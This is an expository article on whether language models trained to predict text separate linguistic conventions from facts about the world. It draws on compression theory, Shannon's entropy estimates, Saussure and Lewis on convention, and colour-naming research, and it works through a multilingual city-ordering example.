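# Does learning to predict text separate linguistic convention from the structure of the world?

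## Prediction, compression and language models

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a document, it computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeatedly choosing the next piece at random according to these probabilities. Developers train a language model by running it on an enormous collection of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives higher probability to what people wrote.

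Some patterns in that text come from linguistic custom and others from the world. English speakers say "milk" and German speakers say "Milch" by custom, but cats drink milk whatever people call it. Good prediction seems to require learning both kinds of pattern, and the training text mixes them without labeling them. Whether training still separates them depends first on what a model's predictions are and how researchers score them.

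### Tokens and prediction loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) examined models including OLMo 2 1B, which has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. On ordinary web text, its tokens average 4.79 characters each.

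At every position in a text the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. Training then looks up p, the probability that fell on the token that really came next, and charges a penalty of −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a token with probability 1/8 costs three. Certainty about the right token costs nothing, and the penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero. Prediction loss is the average penalty over a text of N tokens:

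loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

A lower loss is better. Tokenizers split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so losses per token are not comparable between models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the total loss by the number of characters, and other researchers divide it by the number of bytes in the file.

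### Why predicting text and compressing it are one task

The bits in that definition are the same bits that measure storage on a disk. In a toy language of 1,024 words, a uniform model gives every word the same probability at each step of the sentence "the cat drinks milk". A better model has learned something about English and about cats (the probabilities here are invented for the example).

| Next word | Uniform model | Bits | Better model | Bits |
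|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/8 | 3 |
| cat | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/64 | 6 |
| drinks | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/32 | 5 |
| milk | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Whole sentence | | 40 | | 16 |

The loss is 10 bits per word for the uniform model and 4 for the better one. Real vocabularies are larger. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives a uniform loss of about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens.

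Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, turns these numbers into a file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first words in proportion to their probabilities, so "the" receives one eighth of it. The encoder keeps that eighth, divides it among the possible second words in the same way, and repeats the process for each word that follows. After four words, the remaining interval has a width of 1/8 × 1/64 × 1/32 × 1/4, or 1/65,536. Any string of binary digits that places a number within that interval identifies the sentence, and 17 digits are enough. In general, a text to which the model gives probability P needs −log₂ P bits, rounded up, plus one. The overhead stays below two bits for the entire text, however long it is, because the encoder rounds only once, at the end.

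The decoder repeats the same steps with the same model. The number it receives lies in the eighth assigned to "the", so the first word is "the". The decoder then feeds that word to the model, divides that eighth in the same way, and identifies the second word by which part contains the number.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that a compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding a candidate word to a text makes the compressed file three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that word a probability of 1/8. Gzip, a common file compressor, is a predictor in this sense, though a poor one.

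How low can the loss go? Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, set out the standard decomposition:

expected code length = H(source) + D(source ‖ model)

The entropy, H, is the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, is the number of extra bits that arise because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones, and it is zero only when the two agree on everything the source can produce. Training can reduce D but not H. If the model misses a regularity that would help prediction, D is larger, whether that regularity comes from grammar or from facts about animals.

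### From Shannon's guessing game to general compressors

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how predictable English is. A model that treats 26 letters and a space as equally likely needs 4.76 bits per character. Using letter frequencies reduces that to 4.03, using pairs of letters to 3.32, and using triples to about 3.1. No one had tables for longer sequences, so Shannon asked a person to guess a passage letter by letter and gave them the right answer after each mistake. The person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly the first time, and the errors were concentrated at the beginnings of words and syllables, where a line of thought can branch.

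Shannon saw that the list of errors was a compressed form of the text. A mathematically identical twin of the guesser, given only the corrections, would make the same guesses and so recover the original. In a further test, the subject knew the preceding 100 letters and guessed the next one correctly on the first try in 80 of 100 cases. Shannon used the results to calculate lower and upper bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The test used only 100 samples from a single book, and Shannon warned of considerable sampling error, but the estimate of about one bit per character has held up well.

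In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) trained a model on 583 million words to predict each word from the two before it. The model reached 1.75 bits per character on a separate collection of nearly six million characters. They called the idea "almost moronic" as linguistics, since such a model captures local patterns by counting and captures nothing of meaning or discourse. The result is a useful reference point for how well shallow statistics can predict text.

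Modern models use far more context. When Scheibner and colleagues replayed Shannon's game with four of them, the number of bits needed per character was within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context and was still falling at about 10,000. They also tracked one model during training. It came close to its final performance over short distances early on, but improved much more slowly over long ones. Spelling and most grammar depend on nearby text, so the later gains probably come more from what a document is about, though their source can't be determined from this measurement.

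In a separate line of work, researchers asked whether compression could be used to discover the units of a language. Carl de Marcken, in *Linguistic Structure as Composition and Perturbation* (1996), removed all spaces and punctuation from a million words of English and had a program search for the lexicon that minimised the combined length of the lexicon and the text encoded with it (a two-part code). The program recovered 90.5% of the true words. That score is generous, because a word counted as recovered if it appeared at any level of a nested segmentation, and the segmentation had about five times as many units as there were words. With spaces and punctuation restored, the method compressed the text to 2.12 bits per character, compared with 2.95 for gzip.

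De Marcken also described where the method goes wrong. The phrase "scratching her nose" occurs five times in that collection only because of what the texts happen to describe. A program without access to meaning cannot distinguish it from an idiom such as "kicking the bucket", which is a fact about English, because both are frequent strings. When de Marcken paired 10,000 utterances from mothers' speech to children with symbols for their meanings, the program attached the symbols to the right words with 98.9% accuracy, but it was then no longer learning from text alone.

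Burfoot (2011), in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, went further and proposed compressing large databases as a scientific method, with text databases as the route to a science of language. The systems that eventually did best were developed outside that programme. Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, on a gigabyte of Wikipedia and reduced it to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. Although trained primarily on text, the model also reduced image data to 48.0% and speech recordings to 21.0%, ahead of the specialised formats PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%). (These figures come from the detailed results; the abstract gives 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) Delétang and colleagues attribute this to the model adjusting its predictions, within each 2,048-byte sample, to the bytes it has just processed.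 The result is evidence of a general ability to pick up patterns more than of any knowledge about pictures.

However, the receiver needs the model to decompress the file. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so a compressed gigabyte grows to about 140 times its original size once the model is included. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained much smaller networks, of at most 40 megabytes, on 165 gigabytes of data. These beat the standard compressors even with their own size included, for example reducing audio to 0.49 of its original size against FLAC's 0.54. But they did badly on kinds of data absent from their training, so the method does not guarantee the broad transfer seen in Chinchilla. Another option is to train the network on the file it compresses, since the receiver can then repeat the training and nobody has to send any parameters. *Know Your Limits* (2025)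 reports 0.85 bits per byte of Wikipedia for compressors built on such networks, against 2.58 for gzip.

Models that compress text better also tend to do better on other tasks. Across 31 models and 12 benchmarks, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and average score within each of three areas (knowledge, coding and mathematics). This makes loss a good measure of ability, but it doesn't show which regularities produce the scores. Larger models compress better, with diminishing returns. In *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a curve fitted to 80 models has compressed size falling as a power of the parameter count towards a floor of about 5.3% of the original.

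*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) separates skill at learning a language from prior exposure to any language. Its model trained only on artificial data, then processed Wikipedia in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean with its parameters fixed. Its prediction loss fell from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes of each language, and text alone was enough for most of that improvement. The differences between languages partly reflect their scripts, since an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three.

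### Co-occurrence, embeddings and probes

A low loss shows that a model predicts well. To find out what it has picked up, researchers need other instruments, and the oldest of them is counting which words keep company. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often chance would bring them together:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

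Suppose that a collection contains a million short passages, and that "cat" occurs in 1,000 of them and "milk" in 2,000. By chance alone, we would expect both words to appear together in two passages. If they appear together in 64, the ratio is 32 and the PMI is 5 bits. These are the same bits as before. Learning that a passage contains "milk" provides about 9 bits of information to someone who knows nothing else about the passage, and about 4 bits to someone who already knows that it contains "cat". A PMI of zero means that the words occur independently, and a negative PMI means that they occur together less often than chance would predict.

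An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands of them, that represents a word or a text. One long-standing method computes the PMI of every pair of words and compresses each word's row of scores into a shorter list. Language models learn their own embeddings during training. In both cases, words used in similar ways get similar lists, so one can treat the lists as points in a space and measure the distances between them.

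A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a particular quantity out of a larger model's internal activity. For example, they might run a language model on the names of a thousand cities, record its activity for each, and fit a simple formula that predicts latitude from those recordings. If the formula works on cities that weren't used to fit it, the activity contains information about latitude, though the model may not use that information when it predicts text. A complex enough probe can also compute much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activity, so researchers prefer simple probes and compare them with controls.

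### Parallel data and the BLEU score

Translation is relevant here because two languages can describe the same things with different words. Most translation systems learn from parallel data, which are texts paired with their translations, such as the English and French records of the Canadian parliament. Such texts are scarce for most pairs of languages, so there is a practical reason to ask whether a system could learn from two unrelated collections instead, one in each language.

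Researchers commonly score the output with BLEU, a measure from 2002 that compares a machine's translation with a human one. It computes the share of the machine's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in the human version, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the translation is too short. For example, if the human wrote "the cat drinks milk" and the machine wrote "the cat drinks the milk", four of the machine's five words match (the second "the" doesn't count because the human version has only one), as do two of four pairs, one of three triples and neither of the two four-word sequences. The geometric mean is therefore zero, even though anyone would understand the translation. Pooling the counts over a large set of sentences avoids this problem, and people usually multiply the result by 100. BLEU still measures shared wording,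 not shared meaning, so a suitable synonym scores no better than a wrong word.

### The question and four claims

In the toy example, the better model needed only two bits for "milk". Part of that saving comes from convention, meaning features of a language that could have been different without changing what speakers describe. For example, English uses this word and puts it after the verb. Another part comes from world structure, the regularities that would remain if someone replaced every word and grammar rule. The loss combines both parts into a single number.

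No one has a settled account of what makes language so predictable. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* and suggest that the reason may be how texts divide into ideas, then into smaller ideas, down to single words. A simple random model of that division, with at most four parts at each step, gives an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), close to the 2.56 measured with a language model on 925 stories. The match is suggestive, but the two numbers could agree for other reasons.

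The question, then, is whether learning to predict text separates convention from world structure. People who answer yes may have any of four claims in mind:

- A model learns both kinds of regularity.
- It stores the part that languages share once, instead of keeping a separate copy for each language.
- Someone could match that shared part across languages, and so discover that "cat" corresponds to "Katze" without parallel data.
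- The shared part is true of the world.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another. A model could learn the same facts about cats separately in English and German and still predict both languages well. And if English and German books agreed that cats have nine lives, a model could store that claim once and a translator could match it word for word, even though it is false.

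## Telling convention from the structure of the world

To check whether a model separates convention from the structure of the world, researchers first have to decide what counts as each. That is easy for "dog" and harder for "blue", "July" or "Orion". Linguists have mostly written about what makes a word arbitrary, and philosophers about why people stick to arbitrary choices, but a usable definition of convention needs to cover both.

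### The arbitrary sign

The linguistic half comes from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), which colleagues and students compiled from his lectures after his death. For Saussure, a linguistic sign joins a concept to a sound-image, the mental impression of a sound. The bond is arbitrary in the sense of being unmotivated, because nothing in the concept determines which sound goes with it. The concept of an ox, for example, goes with the sounds b-ö-f in French and o-k-s in German. Speakers still can't choose signs as they like, since no individual can change a sign once a community has settled on it.

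The idea is much older. *Sensus Communis*, a paper on associations between the senses, recounts Hermogenes' argument in Plato's *Cratylus* that if people substituted one name for another, the new name would be as correct as the old one. His argument provides a test for convention, although only for names.

### Lewis on why people keep to a convention

The philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) explains why everyone uses the same word when any word would do. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates it with two people who want to have dinner together, at either Luigi's or Fabio's, and don't care which. Either restaurant works if both choose it. But if they have always met at Luigi's, each has a reason to go there again, because the other will.

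Lewis generalised this. A regularity R in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if the following five things are true and are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on):

1. Everyone follows R.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow R.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
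4. Everyone prefers that all follow R, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would prefer that all follow some other regularity, R′, provided that at least all but one followed that one. Nobody can follow both R and R′ at once.

The fifth clause makes a convention arbitrary. It requires only that the alternative, R′, would sustain itself once people had adopted it. R′ could be somewhat better or worse than R, so the clause is weaker than its frequent paraphrase, that an equally good alternative exists.

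The definition doesn't require anyone to have agreed to R; precedent is enough. This matters for language, because people would have needed a language to negotiate one. Bertrand Russell made fun of the idea of a parliament of speechless elders agreeing to call a cow a cow.

The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that the definition requires too much of the participants. An isolated people who believed theirs was the only possible language would still be speaking by convention. In his view, their practice is arbitrary because the same people could have learned, with about the same effort, an incompatible practice that served about the same purpose. This version is more useful for studying text because it doesn't depend on what speakers think about their own language.

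Lewis's definition of convention covers both calling dogs "dog" and driving on the right. English writers use the word "dog" when they write about dogs, whereas driving on the right is a practice they write about. Here, "convention" means only features of a language, so driving on the right belongs with the social regularities.

### The replacement test

Saussure and Lewis together suggest a working test. A feature of a language is a convention if replacing it with a workable alternative, in every text and in every speaker's habits, would change nothing that the texts describe. A regularity that would remain even if every word and rule were replaced at once belongs to what the texts describe.

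The test requires replacing a convention throughout the language. Reversing the nouns in a single English sentence, "the dog bit the man", changes who was bitten. If all English speakers put the object first, "the man bit the dog" would report the original bite. The test also distinguishes the two phrases that de Marcken's program could not tell apart. If English disappeared, people would still scratch their noses, but the link between kicking a bucket and dying would disappear with the language.

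The test works only for texts about something other than the language they are written in. Dictionaries, crosswords and the sentence "'dog' has three letters" describe language itself, so replacing a word makes them false. Grindrod (2024) argues in *Modelling Language* that a public language is a social object worth studying in its own right, and that language models can serve as scientific models of it. On that view, English is part of the world too, and a grammar book describes part of the world just as an atlas does.

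A feature can also be conventional and still affect prediction. Replacing "dog" with an unused word leaves every count unchanged, so a model with whole words as tokens would reach the same loss. Other replacements change which words help predict others. A German article often indicates the gender of the noun that follows, which can supply at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, because German has three genders. German without gender would describe the same things, but that information would be distributed differently across the text. The test for convention therefore concerns what texts describe, and prediction loss alone can't settle it.

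### Words, grammar and numerals

"Dog" is the easy case, because dogs bark whatever a language calls them. *Takete and Maluma in Action*, a paper on gestures and sounds, points out that the animal is *Hund* in German, *chien* in French and *inu* in Japanese.

Word order is also a convention. English puts the verb before its object and Japanese puts it after, but both can describe the same event. There are few possible orders, so two unrelated languages can easily share one by chance. Pimentel, Roark and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Concept-specific Biases in Form–Meaning Associations*, note that similarities between languages are less informative for word order than for words. An order that many languages share may therefore still be a convention.

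Grammatical gender only sometimes reflects a difference in the world. In German, the word for spoon is masculine, fork is feminine and knife is neuter, and swapping these genders would change nothing about the objects. Most words for people have a gender that matches the person's sex, such as the masculine *Vater* (father) and the feminine *Mutter* (mother), though *Mädchen* (girl) is neuter. Marking sex in grammar is a convention, but the difference it marks exists independently of language.

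Base ten is a notation, but changing it would change some of what people do, and therefore what texts describe. A dozen eggs is written "12" in base ten and "14" in base eight, and the eggs won't divide evenly among five people in either case. But people hold parties for hundredth birthdays and set prices at 9.99. If people counted in base eight, they would hold the big party at the age we call 64, which they would write as "100". The choice of ten is also not entirely arbitrary, because people have ten fingers.

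### Boundaries of colours and constellations

For some words, convention sets the range of meaning as well as the sound. English "blue" covers shades that Russian divides between two everyday words, *goluboy* for lighter ones and *siniy* for darker ones. If English speakers adopted the Russian division, objects would still reflect light as they do now. But the change would be more than a relabelling, because one word would become two. A translator into Russian has to find out which blue the author meant, and translating into English may lose the difference.

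Constellations are partly a matter of convention. Chinese astronomers grouped the stars into figures very different from the Greek ones, and regrouping stars doesn't change their positions. But the groupings are hardly random, since people tend to join bright stars that look close together from Earth. If the names Betelgeuse and Rigel often occur together in text, it could be because both stars are in Orion or because they are near each other in the sky. This ambiguity affects any attempt to recover a star map from word counts.

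### Social regularities

The names of the days are a convention, but the week itself is not, at least by the replacement test. If every word of German were replaced, most German shops would still close one day in seven. The week is not a law of nature either, since Revolutionary France introduced a ten-day week in 1793 and kept it for some years.

We can separate these cases by asking a second question, whether the regularity would still exist if people had adopted a different practice. The Earth's rotation would, but the week would not. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The switch didn't change the Swedish language, but it made many sentences about Swedish traffic false.

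Philosophers sometimes contrast such "institutional" facts with "brute" ones. Property and the value of money rest on convention, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, few philosophers would conclude that statements about them can't be true or false. A model that predicts that shops close on Sundays has therefore learned something true about the world, even though the closing is a convention.

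A country's law is a social regularity too. Switzerland publishes its federal laws in German, French and Italian, all equally binding, and the fine for speeding is the same whichever one the driver reads. Some laws settle an arbitrary choice, such as which side of the road to drive on, but a ban on murder doesn't, so social regularities need not be arbitrary. Law depends on language more closely than traffic does, because changing the wording of a statute can change what is legal. Grindrod also cites the philosopher Robert Stainton on the worry that language would be an odd hybrid, part mental, part abstract and part social. Stainton replies that the world is full of hybrids, such as drivers' licences, the Canadian dollar and the US Constitution.

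The calendar combines all three kinds. The Earth takes about 365.24 days to go around the Sun, and the seasons repeat with its orbit. The Moon repeats its phases every 29.5 days, so twelve cycles take about 354 days, eleven short of a year. That makes twelve a reasonable number of months to try, but no astronomical cycle gives February 28 days and March 31. Those lengths are social, and the months' names are conventions of each language. "July is hot" depends on all three kinds, and is true in Paris but false in Sydney. If a model's embeddings arrange the months in a circle, that shape could come from the seasons, the calendar or both.

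### Are the sounds of words really arbitrary?

Saussure had considered the obvious exception, words that imitate sounds. He answered that they are few and that even they follow custom, since a dog's bark is "bow-wow" in English and *ouaoua* in French. Ordinary language change also removes the resemblance over time. "Pigeon", for example, comes from the Latin *pipio*, which did imitate a sound.

A century later, *Sound-meaning association biases evidenced across thousands of languages* (Blasi, Wichmann and colleagues, 2016) looked for subtler exceptions in lists of up to 100 basic words from nearly two-thirds of the world's languages. The researchers compared how often each sound occurs in words for a given meaning with how often it occurs elsewhere, and kept associations that recurred across continents and language families. Words for "nose" tend to contain n, those for "tongue" l, and those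 for "small" i. The geographical spread suggested that many of these links had arisen independently. The Max Planck Society's *Sound of words is no coincidence* also lists s in words for "sand" and t in words for "stone".

How much does this add up to? Pimentel and colleagues measured it in bits, using 9,148 word lists from 5,189 languages. They trained a small neural network to predict each sound in a word from the sounds before it, as a language model predicts tokens, and then trained another that also received the word's meaning. The difference in loss is the information that meaning gives about form. To keep related languages from inflating the result, they tested each network on a part of the world that it had not seen in training and gave every language family equal weight. Meaning removed about 0.01 bits, or 0.3% of the uncertainty about a word's form. The link was statistically significant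 for 26 of the 100 meanings, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about one. So the effect is real, and very small. (The lists contain only basic vocabulary, so the figure may not hold for other words.)

Some of the individual links may not hold up. Cathcart and Jäger (2024), in *Exploring the evolutionary dynamics of sound symbolism*, traced words through family trees of languages and estimated how often words with a given sound take on a meaning, change or drop out of use. None of the 55 pairs of sound and meaning they plotted showed decisive evidence that the sound is present more often than absent in the long run. This is a stricter standard than the 2016 claim, which was only that a sound is more common in words for one meaning than in words for others. On that fairer comparison, there was still support for the link between l and "tongue", largely because words for "tongue"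 that contain an l are less likely to be replaced, but not for the well-known link between n and "nose". Cathcart and Jäger suspect that some earlier findings came from words that change slowly and from very old contact between neighbouring languages, though they also used a different sample, restricted to fairly large language families.

Listeners do seem to infer some meaning from the sound of foreign words. Hayakawa and Marian (2023), in *Sound-meaning associations allow listeners to infer the meaning of foreign language words*, played 45 pairs of opposites in nine foreign languages to people who spoke only English, who matched them to the correct English meanings more often than chance in every language. Other effects are less consistent. People in many places match made-up words such as "maluma" and "bouba" to rounded shapes, and "takete" and "kiki" to spiky ones. But in *When Does Maluma/Takete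 Fail?*, which used the similar pair "bubu" and "kiki", only 11 of 24 speakers of Syuba, a language of Nepal, made the expected match.

For a model of text, treating words as arbitrary labels is a good approximation. Their sounds would give very little help in matching the vocabularies of two languages.

### Colour words near an efficiency limit

The boundaries of colour words are a bigger exception. The main evidence is the World Color Survey. Researchers showed 330 colour chips, one at a time, to about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages and asked them to name each chip's colour (*Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*).

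Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, proposed that colour vocabularies are good compromises between simplicity and precision. Their model has a speaker who sees a colour and says one word, and a listener who tries to work out the colour. An efficient vocabulary minimises

complexity − β × accuracy

where complexity is the number of bits that the word carries about what the speaker had in mind, and accuracy is the number of bits that it gives the listener about the colour. The number β sets how much accuracy is worth. If β is at most 1, the best vocabulary has a single word for everything and conveys nothing. As β grows, categories split, until every chip has its own word. For each β there is a best possible vocabulary, and together these form a limit that no language can beat.

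Real languages lie close to the limit. A companion paper, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), added American English to the survey and tested the model on languages left out when fitting it. The average distance from the limit was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for an earlier theory that measured complexity by counting common colour terms. The model's predicted categories also resembled the real ones more closely, with a mismatch score of 0.18 compared with 0.47. Changes in β alone accounted for much of the variation between languages.

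The comparison shows that one theory of efficiency fits better than another. It relies on a standard model of human colour vision and on an estimate of how often people need to mention each colour, which the team derived from the same naming data. Testing on left-out languages reduces the risk of circularity but doesn't quite remove it. The same team's *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) responds to a claim that patterns of need shape colour naming by arguing that perception matters as well.

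Researchers later investigated where this efficiency comes from. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of neural networks to play a colour-discrimination game, and the networks arrived at a trade-off very similar to that of human languages. Human biology may therefore not be necessary for efficiency, although the result did depend on the networks having to send discrete symbols. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, traced efficiency to the combined pressures of learning colour words from the previous generation and using them to communicate.

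A community can manage with much less agreement than these models suggest. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, the average speaker of Hadzane, a Tanzanian language, named only 11.7 of 23 coloured tiles, and speakers between them used about eight different terms for each tile. This is far from the near-universal conformity in Lewis's first clause. Even so, 74% of the groups of tiles that a speaker gave the same name fell within a single colour category found in languages worldwide.

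The sound "blue" is almost entirely conventional, but the range of colours it covers is only partly so. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree and measures it by how likely each alternative was to emerge, with colour vocabulary as one of her examples. The replacement test gives the right answer here, since the light doesn't change, but it doesn't show that some replacements would have served speakers worse than others.

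### What writers believe and choose to mention

Text is also a biased sample of the world, because writers mention what they find worth mentioning. This is called reporting bias. Suppose, in an invented example, that writers describe 100,000 cats, of which 100 have three legs. They mention the number of legs for half of the three-legged cats, but for only one in 10,000 of the others. They therefore describe about 50 cats as three-legged and 10 as four-legged. A model that estimated frequencies directly from these counts would predict that most cats have three legs.

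The first test, replacing the language, can't distinguish facts such as the Earth's orbit from patterns that come from writers' interests or shared false beliefs. If every text were translated into Japanese, mentions of three-legged cats would still outnumber the rest five to one, and writers would still say that cats have nine lives. Distinguishing these patterns from facts also requires changing the writers' interests or beliefs. The patterns in the text would then change, even though cats would not.

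| Kind | Example | If the language were replaced | If people had lived or written differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | English speakers call dogs "dog" | The word changes and dogs don't | Another word would have served |
| Social regularity | Most German shops close on Sundays | Remains | Could be different, and so could opening hours |
| World structure | The Earth takes about 365.24 days to go around the Sun | Remains | Remains |
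| Writers' beliefs and choices | Texts mention three-legged cats more often than four-legged ones | Remains | Could be different, with no change in the cats |

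## The argument that good prediction requires learning both

The case for thinking that a good predictor of text has to learn both convention and world structure runs in five steps:

1. A lower prediction loss means a shorter code for the text.
2. What people write depends on the conventions of their language and on what they are writing about.
3. Regularities of both kinds therefore shorten the code, and a model that misses either kind spends extra bits.
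4. Languages differ in their conventions but describe one world.
5. The shortest code for texts in many languages therefore stores the description of the world once, alongside a separate set of conventions for each language.

Steps 1 to 3 support the claim that a model learns both kinds of regularity, and steps 4 and 5 support the claim that it stores the common part once. Step 1 is a mathematical fact, as arithmetic coding shows. Step 4 is only roughly true, since German and Japanese newspapers report on different towns. "World" in that step also has to include social regularities and shared false beliefs, since a short code would store those once too.

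### Sutskever's version

The best-known advocate of this view is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In a conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that a network trained to predict text learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He called the text "a projection of the world".

Later in 2023 he gave a fuller argument in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which survives in a rough automatic transcript, *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*. Take two files, X and Y, and a very good compressor. Compressing them together should take no more space than compressing them separately, because the compressor can use patterns in X to shorten Y. The saving measures what the files have in common:

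shared structure = C(X) + C(Y) − C(X and Y together)

where C is the compressed length in bits. A better compressor finds more of this structure. In one of Sutskever's examples, X is text in one language and Y is text in another, with no translations between them. If some simple function turns the first kind of text into the second, a good compressor will make use of it, and "maybe", he added, even recover the function internally.

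The ideal compressor would replace each file with the shortest program that prints it. The length of that program is the file's Kolmogorov complexity. No other compressor can beat this ideal by more than the length of its own decompression program, because that program and the compressed file together form a program that prints the original. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, since that would require searching all possible programs. Sutskever proposed that a large neural network is a miniature version of this ideal compressor. A network is a circuit that can run small programs, and training searches for settings of that circuit that compress the data well.

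The mathematics covers only the ideal compressor. Sutskever extended the argument to real networks by pointing out a similarity between the two, which he supported with experiments but did not prove. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* describes his main example, a 2020 OpenAI model called iGPT, which learned features useful for classifying images as it learned to predict the next pixel.

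### A worked example with 100 cities

Suppose an English text compares 100 cities by latitude, as in "Oslo is north of Rome". There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of cities, so a model that stores each comparison separately, at one bit each, needs 4,950 bits. But the comparisons depend on one another. If Oslo is north of Berlin and Berlin is north of Rome, then Oslo must be north of Rome. A model can therefore work out every comparison from a single list of the cities from north to south. There are 100! possible lists (100 × 99 × 98 × ... × 1), so specifying the right one takes log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. The list needs fewer bits because it uses the cities' north-to-south order, which no sentence in the text states.

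Now add a German text about the same cities, and suppose that the German names look nothing like the English ones. Suppose too that both texts compare the cities in k unrelated ways, such as latitude, longitude, altitude, population and age. A model that treats the languages separately stores k lists for each:

separate storage = 2k × 525 bits

Alternatively, it can store each list once and add a dictionary that pairs every German name with an English one. There are 100! possible pairings as well, so the dictionary costs another 525 bits:

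shared storage = (k + 1) × 525 bits

With only one kind of comparison (k = 1), sharing saves nothing, since both methods take 1,050 bits. Anyone who has the north–south list in both languages can pair the names rank by rank, so the second list already contains the dictionary. For each further kind of comparison, the German list takes no extra bits. With five kinds, separate storage takes 5,250 bits and shared storage about 3,150.

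In real languages, some words are the same, as "Berlin" is in English and German, so the dictionary needs less space for them than in this example. It needs more space for words such as "blue" that have no exact counterpart. Real lists also share some information because high places tend to have fewer people, which reduces the space needed to store them under either method.

Whether a list is worth storing also depends on how often its facts come up. A model without the order of the cities needs one bit for each comparison of two random cities, so a 525-bit list saves space only if the text contains more than 525 comparisons. If the German text compares altitudes only 100 times, a German altitude list takes more bits than it saves. But a model that already has the English list and the dictionary saves those 100 bits without storing anything more.

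### A short code separates pattern from noise

The list of cities is the first half of a two-part code, as de Marcken's lexicon was:

total length = length of the model + length of the text encoded with the model

The principle of minimum description length is to choose the model that minimizes this total. Regularities go into the model, and what remains unpredictable goes into the encoded text. In the example, the order of the cities is a regularity, while the writer's choice of which two cities to compare next is noise.

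Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, apply this idea to language models through the Kolmogorov structure function. For a text X and a limit of α bits on the model, the function gives the shortest possible encoding of the text:

h(α) = the smallest value of −log₂ P(X) among models of at most α bits

As the limit on model size rises, the best model first learns the patterns that save the most bits, such as grammar, then common facts, and then rarer facts. Eventually only noise is left, and a larger model just memorises it.

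A newer variant takes computing time into account. Encrypted text looks random to an observer who cannot break the code, though it has a simple structure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) therefore defines epiplexity as the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) states this definition as the length of the program that minimises the two-part total among all programs that run within a time limit T.

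All of these methods separate pattern from noise, and conventions are part of the pattern. English speakers put "the" before nouns, and cats drink milk. Both regularities shorten the code, so both belong in the model, but code length doesn't distinguish the convention from the fact about the world. This is the main objection to using the argument to claim that learners separate the two. Pan and colleagues use a "syntax model" and a "knowledge model", but they built that division into their artificial source of text and did not show that a learner would discover it.

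Paraphrase partly separates linguistic convention from facts about the world. English speakers can express the same fact as "Oslo is north of Rome" or "Rome lies south of Oslo", so a short code will store a list of the cities in order once and handle the choice of wording separately. But the list still consists of English names, because with only English text it isn't useful to have one entry for the city and another for the word "Rome". Adding German text would make separate entries useful, because a dictionary helps only if "Rome" and "Rom" lead to the same place in the list.

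When text comes in two languages, a compressor can therefore save space by separating names from what they name. But what the languages share doesn't exactly match the structure of the world. It includes conventions common to both, such as writing numbers in base ten, and leaves out facts that appear in only one, such as a fact about a village that only German writers mention.

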